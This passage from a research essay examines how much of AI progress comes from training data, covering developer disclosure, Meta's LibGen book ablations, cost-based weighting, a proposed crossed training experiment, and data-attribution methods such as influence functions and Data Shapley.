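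A single formula covers both examples. Let G be the gain from having both inputs instead of neither, and let I be the interaction, the amount by which G exceeds the sum of the gains from each input alone. Then

sum of the two removal losses = G + I

Shapley value of an input = its removal loss − I/2

For the news example, G is 22 and I is 22 − (20 + 20) = −18, so the losses add up to 4. For R1-Zero, G is 71 and I is 71 − (16 + 0) = 55, so the losses add up to 126 points, or 177% of G. The losses are shares of G only when I is zero. Calculating I requires scores with both inputs, with each one alone and with neither, but most removal experiments report two of these four scores.

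The last of the four is often the hardest to get. It is easy to guess in the R1-Zero example, but building a corpus with neither newspapers nor copies of their stories would require finding every copy. Fan and colleagues searched for exact matches of 50 consecutive words or word pieces, which would miss paraphrases.

The news publishers that Fan and colleagues removed made up about 4% of their corpus. If someone divided a corpus into 25 pieces of that size and removed each in turn, keeping the other 24, each removal might cause no measurable loss, because the remaining pieces would contain most of the same information. The measured losses would then add up to zero, although a model trained on no text would learn nothing. Exact Shapley values would divide the total gain properly among the pieces, but computing them requires training a model on every subset, which for 25 pieces means more than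 33 million models.

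## What do developers withhold, and can spending figures replace it?

Researchers could remove blocked websites or modern text from a corpus because they had the whole corpus. Outsiders can't do the same for the leading commercial models because the developers don't publish what they train on. Estimates of data's contribution to those models therefore depend on guesses about undisclosed quantities, or on substitutes such as developers' spending.

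### Four missing quantities

An outsider would want to know how many tokens came from each source, what share of those tokens other models generated, which models those were, how many human labels and practice tasks the developer used after pre-training, and what the developer found in its own ablations.

When a developer reveals only the training compute, outsiders have to guess how it was split between parameters and tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, so that it will be cheap to run. An outsider who assumes 20 tokens per parameter will infer a larger model trained on less text, which should reach a slightly lower loss than the real model does. To explain the difference, the outsider has to conclude that each token was worth only about 0.64 of an ordinary one, even though the text was ordinary.

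The total number of tokens wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't show what mixture of data was used. Someone who knew only the token count would have to attribute the gain from a better mixture, such as one with Wikipedia added, to the recipe.

The synthetic share matters because synthetic data hides compute that the developer spent on another model. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 gives a total of 36 trillion tokens and says that earlier Qwen models synthesized trillions of them, which could mean 6% or more than half. Undisclosed distillation can also distort an estimate. Suppose three models in a sample of ten were distilled without disclosure. If those three have compute multipliers of 33, like DistilBERT, and the other seven have multipliers of 3, the geometric average is about 6, twice the correct figure for models trained without a teacher.

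Even less is public about post-training. The newsletter post from Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models improved compute efficiency roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. Nobody can divide that gain between the training method, the compute and the human work without knowing how many practice problems people wrote or how much compute was used to train on them. Anthropic has estimated a threefold gain a year from post-training, but calls the estimate informal and doesn't explain it.

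A developer's ablations could replace much of this guesswork. The developer can change one data source while keeping the recipe and compute fixed, using much larger models than academic researchers can afford to train.

### What developers disclose

Developers used to describe their data in more detail. The 2017 paper introducing the transformer reported using about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, according to a Business Insider story, *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025). OpenAI explained in 2019 that it had collected GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit. But in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety.

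Later documents mostly name broad categories. Meta's model card for Llama 4 describes the data as "a mix of publicly available, licensed data and information from Meta's products and services." Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 adds paid contractors, data-labelling services and synthetic data to a similar list, but gives no amounts for any of them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no criteria, using the companies' main models from around May 2025. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Another ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, declined or didn't reply. The table gives the percentage of criteria each company met in three areas. Data acquisition covers where the data came from and how the company obtained them. Data properties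 covers the data's size, languages, subjects and availability to outsiders.

| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% | 11% |
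| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% | 26% |

Of the 13 developers, only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how much data they used, and only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for the final training run. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. None of the 13 published the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported, so outsiders can't check how much of a score comes from test questions that were in the training data.

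Even a high score doesn't guarantee numbers that an investigator could use. Wan and colleagues ask only for the five largest sources of each kind, and they generally award the point if a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

The average score across all 100 criteria fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since only nine criteria stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its model, but it gave no figure for the next one. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see compute as a competitive advantage. IBM received full marks, which shows that a company can disclose far more.

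### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission released a template for it in July 2025. Developers must name large public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, and identify models on the market that they used to generate synthetic data. The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

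The list of domains could help researchers build a similar corpus, but the amounts are too coarse for attributing progress. A developer reports the size of its text data by choosing one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. GPT-3 and Chinchilla would both fall in the middle range, though Chinchilla trained on nearly five times as many tokens. DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, and Qwen3, with 36 trillion, would both fall in the top range.

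California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, how it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. Developers can give the number of data points in general ranges. Shortly before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

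A developer could comply with both laws without disclosing how many tokens came from each source, how much labelling people did, or the results of training a model without one of its sources. The laws mainly help copyright owners and users find out whether a kind of data was used, which is much easier to determine than how much it contributed.

### Meta's experiments with pirated books

Lawsuits have revealed some of what companies prefer to keep private. In June 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), ruled for Meta against thirteen authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. According to the ruling, about two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and two collections of books.

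The ruling also describes how Meta decided that it wanted more books. In October 2022 it downloaded Library Genesis, or LibGen, a large collection of pirated books and articles, to find out whether training on it was worthwhile. If it was, Meta planned to license those works or similar ones. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but many publishers didn't hold the necessary rights and only one proposed a price. In spring 2023 Meta decided to train on the pirated copies instead.

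The judge's account of the facts omits the results of Meta's tests, but Business Insider reported them from an internal document in the court files. Meta replaced part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retrained the model. Adding science, technology and fiction books raised performance by 4.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and adding only fiction raised it by 6%. On SIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, the gains were as high as 5.5%.

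These are rare measurements of what a particular source did for a commercial model, but they don't translate into a share of progress. The reported figures don't include the size of the model, how much text the books replaced or how much the scores varied between runs. It's also unclear whether the percentages are relative gains or percentage points. If they are points, a 5-point gain on BoolQ would correspond to a compute multiplier of about 3.2 if tenfold compute would have added 10 points, or 1.8 if it would have added 20.

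It is also odd that fiction alone did better than fiction with science and technology. This may be noise, or the two mixtures may have displaced different amounts of other text. To illustrate the value of books, the Business Insider story uses a BoolQ question about whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*. A researcher says a model could answer it only if Tolkien's books were in its training data. But BoolQ supplies a Wikipedia passage with each question, so a model can answer without having trained on the novels. The gain may come from practice with long, coherent text, which one of Meta's expert witnesses gave as a reason to train on books.

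According to the story, a Meta engineer says on LinkedIn that they ran more than 100 ablations while working on Llama 4 and earlier models. If so, Meta probably knows much more about the value of its sources than the court documents show. Nick Vincent, a computer scientist quoted in the story, suggests that one reason to keep such results private is that they would give the owners of useful text a basis for asking to be paid.

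Outsiders have also tried to measure the effect of pirated books without a developer's help. *Cloze Encounters* tests how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google fill in a missing name in passages from books that were in Books3, a collection of pirated books, and from books that weren't. Famous books are probably more likely to be in the collection and also more discussed elsewhere on the web, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore use an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a book was in Books3 but shouldn't otherwise affect a model's score on it.

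Matthew Sag, a law professor, objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the test measures memorization, and that earlier researchers had used the same task to measure it. His objection seems right for the question of AI progress, because a model that can supply a character's name has retained something from the book or from writing about it, but may be no better at reasoning or programming.

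### Models with public corpora

A few developers publish the whole corpus along with the model. Ai2 does this for its OLMo models, and Kandpal and colleagues did it for the models they trained on openly licensed text. Karpathy's nanochat also trains on public corpora. Many other models called "open" have public weights but private data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the three most influential developers of open-weight models in the transparency index, averaged 30 out of 100 overall.

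The fully documented models are well behind the leading ones. Ai2 trained its largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion parameters, on up to 6 trillion tokens. That is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, roughly a hundredth of what the largest runs have probably used. When Ai2 released the model in March 2025, it called it the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheaper model from the previous summer, on a group of academic tests. The 7-billion-parameter model from Kandpal and colleagues scored far below Qwen3 8B.

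Estimates based on documented models may therefore not apply to the leading ones, and could be too high or too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that documented models gained a multiplier of 2 from data and 1.5 from recipes over some period. Data's share of the gain, measured in logarithms, is 63%. If the leading developers had the same recipes but also paid experts for much better data, their data multiplier might be 4, and data's share would be 77%. But the documented models might have gained much of their 2 by learning from the outputs of stronger models, which the leading developers couldn't do. If the leading developers' data multiplier was only 1.3, data's share would be 39%.

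More models of the same kind would not reduce this uncertainty. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute are also the most secretive. Secrecy also affects existing estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the value of extra compute from three families of Llama models, and Meta's transparency score has since halved.

### Weighting inputs by cost

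When economists can't observe how much an input contributes, they often use what firms pay for it. This is why the calculation for the US economy gave labor a weight of about 65%. The justification is that a firm in a competitive market keeps hiring until the output from one more hour of work is worth no more than the wage. In symbols,

p × ∂Q/∂L = w

where Q is output, p its price, L hours of labor and w the hourly wage. Multiplying both sides by L/(pQ) gives

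(∂Q/∂L) × (L/Q) = wL/(pQ)

The left side is the percentage by which output grows when labor grows by 1%. The right side is the wage bill divided by revenue. If the firm makes no profit beyond the normal return on its capital, revenue equals total cost, so labor's share of costs measures how much output responds to labor. An economist can then calculate that response from the firm's accounts instead of running an experiment.

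The formula works badly for web text, whose price is close to zero. It gives web text a weight close to zero too, however much a model depends on it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) points out that developers have collected most training data from the public internet "for virtually no cost", while hardware and energy are expensive. Even with recent licensing deals, it adds, most of the authors whose writing developers use are not paid.

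At a price of zero, the formula would also predict that developers keep adding text until another page is worth nothing. They stop sooner because processing each extra token takes compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, when a developer splits compute optimally between tokens and parameters, 1% more of either reduces the loss above E by about 0.18% and takes 1% more compute. The accounts therefore record the whole benefit of extra text as a return on chips, so cost-share weighting has the same problem as scaling laws.

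Even where text has a price, that price depends heavily on the law. Meta downloaded LibGen's books for free, though it had considered paying up to $100 million for licences. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of pirated books. These sums differ because of how the companies got the books and what they risked in court, and have little to do with how much the books improved the models.

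The District Court also held that authors aren't entitled to the market for licensing their books as training data when, as in Meta's case, the use is transformative. The same judge wrote that in many circumstances companies will need to pay copyright owners, because AI-written books could reduce sales of books written by people. So a change in legal doctrine could raise the cost share of books from nearly zero to a substantial level without changing how much a model learns from them.

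### What developers spend

IBM and Writer are the only companies in the transparency index that disclosed what their models cost. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for searches over training settings, the final pre-training run and post-training. Writer put its cost at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues put data's share of the spending at 40% for IBM and 0% for Writer.

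Writer must have done some work on its data, so the zero probably reflects how it sorted its expenses. IBM describes its 40% as data processing, so that isn't a payment to authors. Filtering and cleaning text may well be worth that much, but the figure doesn't measure what the original authors contributed. Both models are also tiny compared with those of the leading developers, who publish no such breakdown.

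For those developers, the best public evidence of data spending is their suppliers' revenue. The Epoch AI post puts the revenue of Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and rate training examples, at more than $1 billion, and guesses that its competitor Scale AI earned a similar amount. It also says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, such as simulated websites where a model learns to complete tasks. "Billions" could mean $2 billion or $9 billion, and nobody can calculate data's share of costs from these figures without the matching compute bill.

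Cost shares make more sense for this commissioned work than for web text, because developers choose how much of it to buy and could spend the same money on chips. Physicians may also be paid more than people who rate short answers because their work is more valuable. Jorgenson and Griliches interpreted wage differences this way when they corrected for schooling. Still, a supplier's revenue also covers its profits and management costs, and some of the work it sells is used to test models rather than train them.

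A practice environment can also train several generations of models, so assigning its whole price to the first one overstates how much human work that model used and understates it for later ones. Economists spread the cost of a machine over the years in which firms use it. Doing the same for practice environments would require knowing how long they remain useful.

### Pricing the unpaid writing

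Because web text has a price of zero, Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at very low wages, the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They conclude that paying for data should be the largest expense in building a language model, and ask whether developers could afford it.

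These estimates would greatly change the weights. The table applies different weights to the growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year and training data grows 2.5-fold. It treats all spending other than data as compute. Data's share of input growth is its weight times the logarithm of 2.5, divided by the sum of that product and compute's weight times the logarithm of 5.

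| Source of the weight | Data's share of costs | Data's share of input growth |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's spending | 0% | 0% |
| IBM's spending | 40% | 28% |
| Writing costs 10 times as much as training | 91% | 85% |
| Writing costs 1,000 times as much as training | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The growth in tokens and compute is the same in every row, so the shares differ only because of the price assigned to the text. The shares also leave out improvements in methods and data quality, and they treat tokens and compute as separate inputs even though the two largely rise together.

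Replacement cost is a reasonable basis for arguing about what authors deserve, but a poor measure of how much their writing contributed to a model. Nobody would commission most of the pages in a web crawl, because many add little that other pages don't. When Fan and colleagues removed news publishers' pages, about 4% of the corpus, the average score hardly changed, yet reporters would have charged a great deal to write those pages. An estimate based on one wage and one writing speed also ignores differences in quality, as does the cost of crawling.

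A higher wage for expert authors would fix some of this, but wages still measure the author's labor. A mathematician may have spent a year on a short proof that appears on thousands of pages. Paying for every copy would overstate that labor, while paying only for the time needed to type the proof would leave out nearly all of it.

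## Which measurements could isolate human data?

We can't tell from prices how a text affected a model, so the evidence has to come from training models or from developers' records. Patel and Han varied the recipe and the corpus, while other teams removed certain kinds of human writing. A single experiment that varied the recipe, the corpus and the kinds of human writing included would measure the effect of human data more directly.

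### A crossed experiment with human origin as a third factor

Millidge's version of the test would use a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each to train one model on 2022 data (perhaps the Pile) and another on 2025 data (perhaps Qwen3's training corpus). Outsiders can't run it as described because Alibaba hasn't published that corpus.

A more detailed project proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research, aims to find the compute multiplier of better data alone. The experiments would train models at several scales on raw web pages, then on deduplicated, filtered and finally enriched ones, while keeping the architecture, tokenizer, optimizer, settings, numeric precision and evaluation fixed. They would also test every combination of old and new recipes with old and new data, and use Shapley values to divide the compute savings between recipe and data. Another part of the project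 would generate training data with models of different ability and measure how well models trained on that data perform. But the proposal doesn't combine this part with the comparison of recipes and data, so it would not show how the value of human writing changes with the recipe and the corpus.

A design that does could have these factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Recipe | GPT-2 (2019), OLMo-2 (2025) |
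| Corpus | One public web corpus from 2019, one from 2025 |
| Tokens written by people | 100%, 50%, 0% |
| Training compute | 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP |

That makes 12 combinations of recipe, corpus and human share. With three budgets and three random seeds, the experiment needs 108 training runs.

A model has to write the remaining tokens. A commercial chatbot would bring in human writing and labels from outside the corpus, so the experimenters could instead use models they are training anyway. For each recipe and corpus, the all-human model trained with 10^21 FLOP, which has about 2.9 billion parameters, would rewrite pages from its own corpus. The model trained with the 2019 recipe and corpus will probably rewrite pages poorly, but developers in 2019 were in roughly the same position.

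Even the corpus with no human tokens contains what people wrote, in different words. Comparing it with the fully human corpus therefore measures how well rewritten text substitutes for the originals, not what would happen without the human writing.

Experimenters can vary labels with less compute, because they can copy one pre-trained model and post-train each copy differently. One copy could learn from demonstrations that people wrote, another from demonstrations that the model wrote for the same prompts, and a third from neither. If each version takes 1% of the pre-training compute, all three add 3%.

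Researchers should evaluate every model on the same tests: loss per character on a fixed collection of text, the easy OLMES questions, short programming problems, and exam questions written after the newest corpus was collected. Each test needs its own multiplier, since a corpus can improve results on one test and worsen them on another.

Scores from the seven repeated nanochat runs ranged over 1.7 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. With three seeds per cell, the difference between two cells would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. The average effect of the recipe at each budget would have a smaller standard error, about 0.2, because 18 runs use the old recipe and 18 the new one. Scores may vary less for larger models, but an interaction worth half a point would still be hard to detect.

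### What it would cost

The 108 runs take about 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it at the largest budget. Tuning adds 0.9 × 10^23 if each combination gets 25 trial runs at 10^20 FLOP and five at 10^21. The total of 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP is the same as for a seven-by-seven grid like Patel and Han's with one run per cell at 10^22 FLOP. It is a little over 2% of the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP that outside estimates give for GPT-4.

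That is about 340,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their top speed, somewhat more than Qin and colleagues used. At $3 per chip-hour, the rate that nanochat's costs imply, it would cost about $1 million. The seven-by-seven grid would cost about the same and show how progress varied from year to year, but it would include no repeated runs and show nothing about human origin.

The old corpus, OpenWebText, is too small for a fair comparison. At 10^22 FLOP, a model with 9 billion parameters trains on about 183 billion tokens, which would take 20 passes over OpenWebText. Part of the new corpus's advantage would therefore come from its size. To separate size from quality, the experimenters could also train a model with each recipe on a 9-billion-token sample of the new corpus, which would add about 12% to the cost.

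### Counting the compute spent on data

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should compare ways of choosing data at equal total compute, including the compute used to find each method. Counting that compute can greatly change the efficiency multiplier credited to a method. According to *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a post from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, scoring and filtering 15 trillion tokens to make FineWeb-Edu took about 6,000 H100-hours, while the whole project, including experiments, took about 80,000. Token efficiency rose roughly eightfold.

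Suppose that gain saves eight times the compute for a training run of 10^22 FLOP. The next table shows the multiplier under different accounting rules, again assuming chips run at 40% of their top speed.

| Compute counted | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| The training run only | 8.0 |
| The run and the scoring | 4.3 |
| The run and the whole project | 0.6 |
| The run and a tenth of the project | 3.7 |

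The last row applies if ten such runs share the corpus. Since people reuse public corpora many times, attributing the whole project's compute to one run would be as misleading as ignoring it. Experimenters should report the multiplier for the training run alone, the upstream compute, and the number of runs needed for the data work to save at least as much compute as it used, which is two in this example.

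For the rewritten text, the upstream compute is modest at the largest budget. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third as many as training on it. The 2.9-billion-parameter generator therefore uses about 10^21 FLOP to write 183 billion tokens and about as much again to read the source pages. Including the compute used to train the generator, this adds nearly a third to the compute of a 10^22 FLOP run.

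### What the crossed experiment leaves open

The experimenters choose the compute, the number of tokens and the recipe independently, so none of these has to rise with the others, as they usually do in published models. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the study of image classifiers, one of the researchers says that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help the analysis substantially. The researcher also warns that techniques for training large models often do worse than older methods at small scale. The smallest runs in the crossed experiment would therefore probably understate what the new recipe contributed.

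The experiment's largest runs would still use only about a ten-thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs. Three compute budgets are enough to estimate whether each multiplier grows or shrinks with scale, but a small error in that trend becomes a large one when extrapolated to 10,000 times more compute. The experiment also covers only public corpora and recipes, so it would not measure the effect of the text and practice tasks that developers buy.

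### The same recipe on each year's text

The Manifund proposal also includes a simpler experiment, which would use one recipe to train a separate model on a dataset from each year between 2014 and 2026. Since the recipe never changes, any trend has to come from the text or from how well it suits that recipe.

The trend would combine improvements in the web with improvements in curation, meaning how developers extract, filter and mix pages. A second series could separate them by applying one fixed pipeline to every year's raw crawl. As an invented example, suppose the multiplier between 2014 and 2026 is 10 with each year's own pipeline and 1.5 with the fixed one. On a logarithmic scale, the web then accounts for 18% of the gain and curation for the other 82%.

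Experiments can also vary curation in smaller steps. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares 23 data recipes, including six that mix high-ranked and low-ranked web pages in different proportions and four that change how much repetition a filter tolerates. Testing a few of these variations would show which part of the pipeline mattered.

The year of a crawl is a poor guide to the age of its text. *Dated Data* (2024) shows this with Wikipedia, whose articles exist in dated versions. A 2023 release of Common Crawl contains many article versions from as early as 2016, and more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama, an open training corpus, predate 2023. The experimenters would have to sort pages by the date they were written, where they can find it, or accept a trend that understates how much the web changed.

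The age of the test can even reverse the trend. *No News is Good News* (2021) reports a small version of this experiment, in which the same 128-million-parameter transformer was trained on 10-gigabyte samples of Common Crawl from 2013, 2016 and 2020. The test was the One Billion Word Benchmark, made from 2011 news. Models trained on later crawls did worse because their text was further in time from the test. Using that benchmark to measure progress in data would suggest that the web had been getting worse. Tests from several years would reduce this bias.

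The later crawls also omit sites that block crawlers and include pages that language models wrote. A corpus from 2026 therefore has a lower and unknown share of human text, and this design can't separate the effect of that share from the effects of the corpus's other differences. But the design is cheap, since covering thirteen years with two pipelines and three seeds, at 10^21 FLOP per run, takes about 54,000 chip-hours, or $160,000.

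### Influence functions

Both experiments compare separately trained models. Data attribution uses one trained model and scores each training document for its effect on that model's behavior. If the scores for human-written documents could be added up, the total might seem to give the human share without needing old recipes or old corpora.

The best-known method is the influence function, which estimates how much the loss on a test text would change if one document had been missing from training. Retraining a language model once per document is impossible, so the method uses gradients. A gradient lists how much the loss on a text would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. For a training document z and a test text z′, the influence is

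I(z, z′) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

where g(z) and g(z′) are the two gradients and H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. Dividing I by the number of training documents gives the predicted rise in test loss from removing z. The score is high when learning from z moves the weights in a direction that also helps on z′.

A model with a single weight w shows how the influence estimate works and where it fails. Let the loss on a number x be ½(w − x)². Trained on 1, 2, 3 and 6, the model settles at their average, w = 3, and its loss on a test value of 4 is 0.5. The gradients are −3 for the training example 6 and −1 for the test value, and H is 1, so the influence is 3. The predicted rise in loss from removing the 6 is 3 divided by the four training examples, or 0.75. Retraining without the 6 gives w = 2 and a loss of 2, a rise of 1.5. The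 estimate is half the true effect because it extrapolates from a tiny change in how much the example counts in training to its removal. With millions of examples, the error for a single one would be much smaller, but removing a large group brings the error back.

Language models also violate the method's assumptions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) explains that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, that developers rarely train that long, and that the usual repairs change what the method estimates. Inverting H for a large model also takes too much computation. Of the three shortcuts the paper tests, one compares gradients without using H, and the other two approximate it.

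Researchers checked influence scores against retraining. For each of several facts and grammatical patterns, such as "There are few cars", they removed the sentences that contained it and trained a second model to confirm that the model no longer learned that fact or pattern. They then checked whether the influence scores pointed to the removed sentences. Their models resembled GPT-2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern.

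Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether the gradients help at all. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a standard keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. The benchmarks differ in corpus, queries and task, so nobody can tell which difference is responsible. Comparing two released models with different recipes and different text has the same problem.

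### Data Shapley

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document and keeping the rest. Data Shapley instead gives each document its Shapley value, and exact values would require a training run for every possible subset of the corpus. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the original shortcut for estimating these values, which puts the documents in a random order, adds them one at a time, records the change in performance at each step, and stops once further documents add almost nothing. It then averages the changes over many random orders.

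For a corpus divided into 25 sources, 100 random orders of the sources take at most 2,500 runs. At 10^20 FLOP per run, that would still be about half the compute of the whole three-factor experiment.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining altogether. They divide the run into its individual updates, each of which changes the loss on a test text by a small amount. To a first approximation, a document's contribution to one update is

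η × g(z) · g(z′)

where η is the learning rate and the dot product measures how closely the two gradients point the same way. A document's value is the sum over all the updates that used it. A more precise version adds a term for interactions within a batch, so near-copies of a document share its value. The first version takes hardly longer than ordinary training, and the second about twice as long.

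Wang and colleagues tested it on a small GPT-2 model and a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. About 16% of the text had a negative value, and retraining without that text reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. That is a multiplier of 1.33 for the second run alone, or 0.57 if we also count the first run, which produced the values.

The method can also link rewritten text to its source. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write texts that shared only a topic with a particular training document. The method still ranked the original document around 142nd to 146th in value for those texts, out of roughly 320,000, while keyword search ranked it near 21,000th. Similar scores might help credit the person who wrote the web page behind a synthetic tutorial.

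### Why document values don't add up to a share of progress

Wang and colleagues' document values add up to approximately the total drop in loss during a training run, not the improvement from one model to the next. An untrained model with GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. If an old model finishes training at 2.6 and a new one at 2.4, the values add up to about 8.2 in the old run and 8.4 in the new one, while the progress between them is 0.2. Each total is attributed entirely to the documents and none of it to the architecture or the optimizer, even if a better optimizer produced the whole 0.2. Comparing the two sets of values wouldn't isolate the data's contribution, because a better optimizer also raises the values of documents that haven't changed.

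The values also depend on when the model saw each document. For a test on mathematical text, Wang and colleagues found that general web pages helped in the first few training steps, then their value dropped to about zero, while papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, kept a high value. The web pages may have taught the model the English it needed to learn from the papers.

Adding up documents' influence scores doesn't even give the effect of removing them as a group. Matlin and colleagues describe another team's attempt to use the scores to make a small model less toxic. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the corpus cut it by 33%, but raised perplexity by 21%. Matlin and colleagues also warn that estimates don't carry over between removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing part of the mixture. *From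 Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

An expert witness for Meta estimated that a single book affected performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which is indistinguishable from noise. Adding a whole collection of books raised some scores by about 5%. The collection's effect therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the single-book estimate by the number of books.

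### Sources that owners withdraw

When the owners of a source remove it, researchers can compare models or texts affected by the removal with others that weren't. Gizmodo reported that Books3, a collection of pirated books, disappeared from its main host in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group sent a takedown notice, and later researchers had to train without it. *Stacked from One* (2026) compares models further trained with and without Books3, and finds higher perplexity without it on scientific papers, old books and mathematical text. But perplexity on book-like text favors models trained on books, so this is limited evidence about general ability.

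*Cloze Encounters* goes further by estimating an effect in commercial models. Its sample has 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. It uses year of publication as the instrumental variable because Books3 covered some years much better than others. Almost 14% of the books in Books3 came from 2013 and 2014.

The calculation divides the difference in scores between years by the difference in coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Books3 has 60% of the sampled books from one year and 20% from another, and a model fills in the missing name correctly 30% of the time for the first year and 26% for the second. Including a book then adds 4/0.4 = 10 points. This works only if the year affects scores through Books3 alone, which would be false if, for example, people discussed books from the well-covered years more on the web.

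The estimated gain in accuracy was 21% to 23% for OpenAI's models and 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The gain was larger for less popular books. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had no detectable gain, although Meta is known to have trained Llama models on Books3. The biggest models in the three-factor experiment were about that size, so experiments with such models could miss part of what books contribute.

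Sites that block AI crawlers allow a similar comparison. Fan and colleagues cite a loss of 5% to 7% of the tokens in three major web corpora by April 2024. Researchers could test successive models on material these sites published after the block, and on similar material from open sites. If scores on the blocked sites' material fell behind, the gap would be an estimate of what crawling those sites had contributed.

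This assumes that developers respect the blocks, have no licence for the sites and can't find the stories elsewhere. Common Crawl applies a block only when it crawls, so its earlier releases still contain older pages from the same sites, and the withdrawal affects only new writing. Licences do the opposite by giving one developer a source that others lack. Reddit's deals with OpenAI and Google, reportedly worth $60 million a year, are an example, but both companies changed much else about their models at the same time.

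Researchers who train their own models can reduce the computation this comparison needs by adding the withdrawn source only at the end of training, as Fan and colleagues did with medical pages. Training each version of their larger model from the beginning would have meant processing 17 times as many tokens. The method is approximate because it measures only the value of a source late in training.

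### Disclosures that only developers can make

Developers could settle several of these questions from records they already have. The most useful disclosures would be narrower than a published corpus:

| Disclosure | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Tokens processed and distinct tokens, by source and year of writing | How much of the growth in data was new text and how much was repetition |
| Tokens written by models, with the generator and its compute | How much training compute moved into other models |
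| Human demonstrations, ratings and practice tasks, with hours worked | How much human work went into post-training |
| Ablation results, with model size, amount of text replaced and variation between seeds | The compute multiplier of each source at large scale |
| Results from old recipes on new corpora and the reverse | Whether data or recipes improved more at large scale |

Meta's results on books, which became public through court filings in the authors' lawsuit, lack nearly all the details in the fourth row. Publishing those details would require no new training. The measurements in the last row might require it, if a developer has never trained such mixed models. A company whose main model took 10^26 FLOP could train one model for each of the eight combinations of old or new recipe, old or new corpus, and high or low share of human data, using 10^24 FLOP each. That would take 8% of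 the main model's compute, or about $17 million at the chip price used above.

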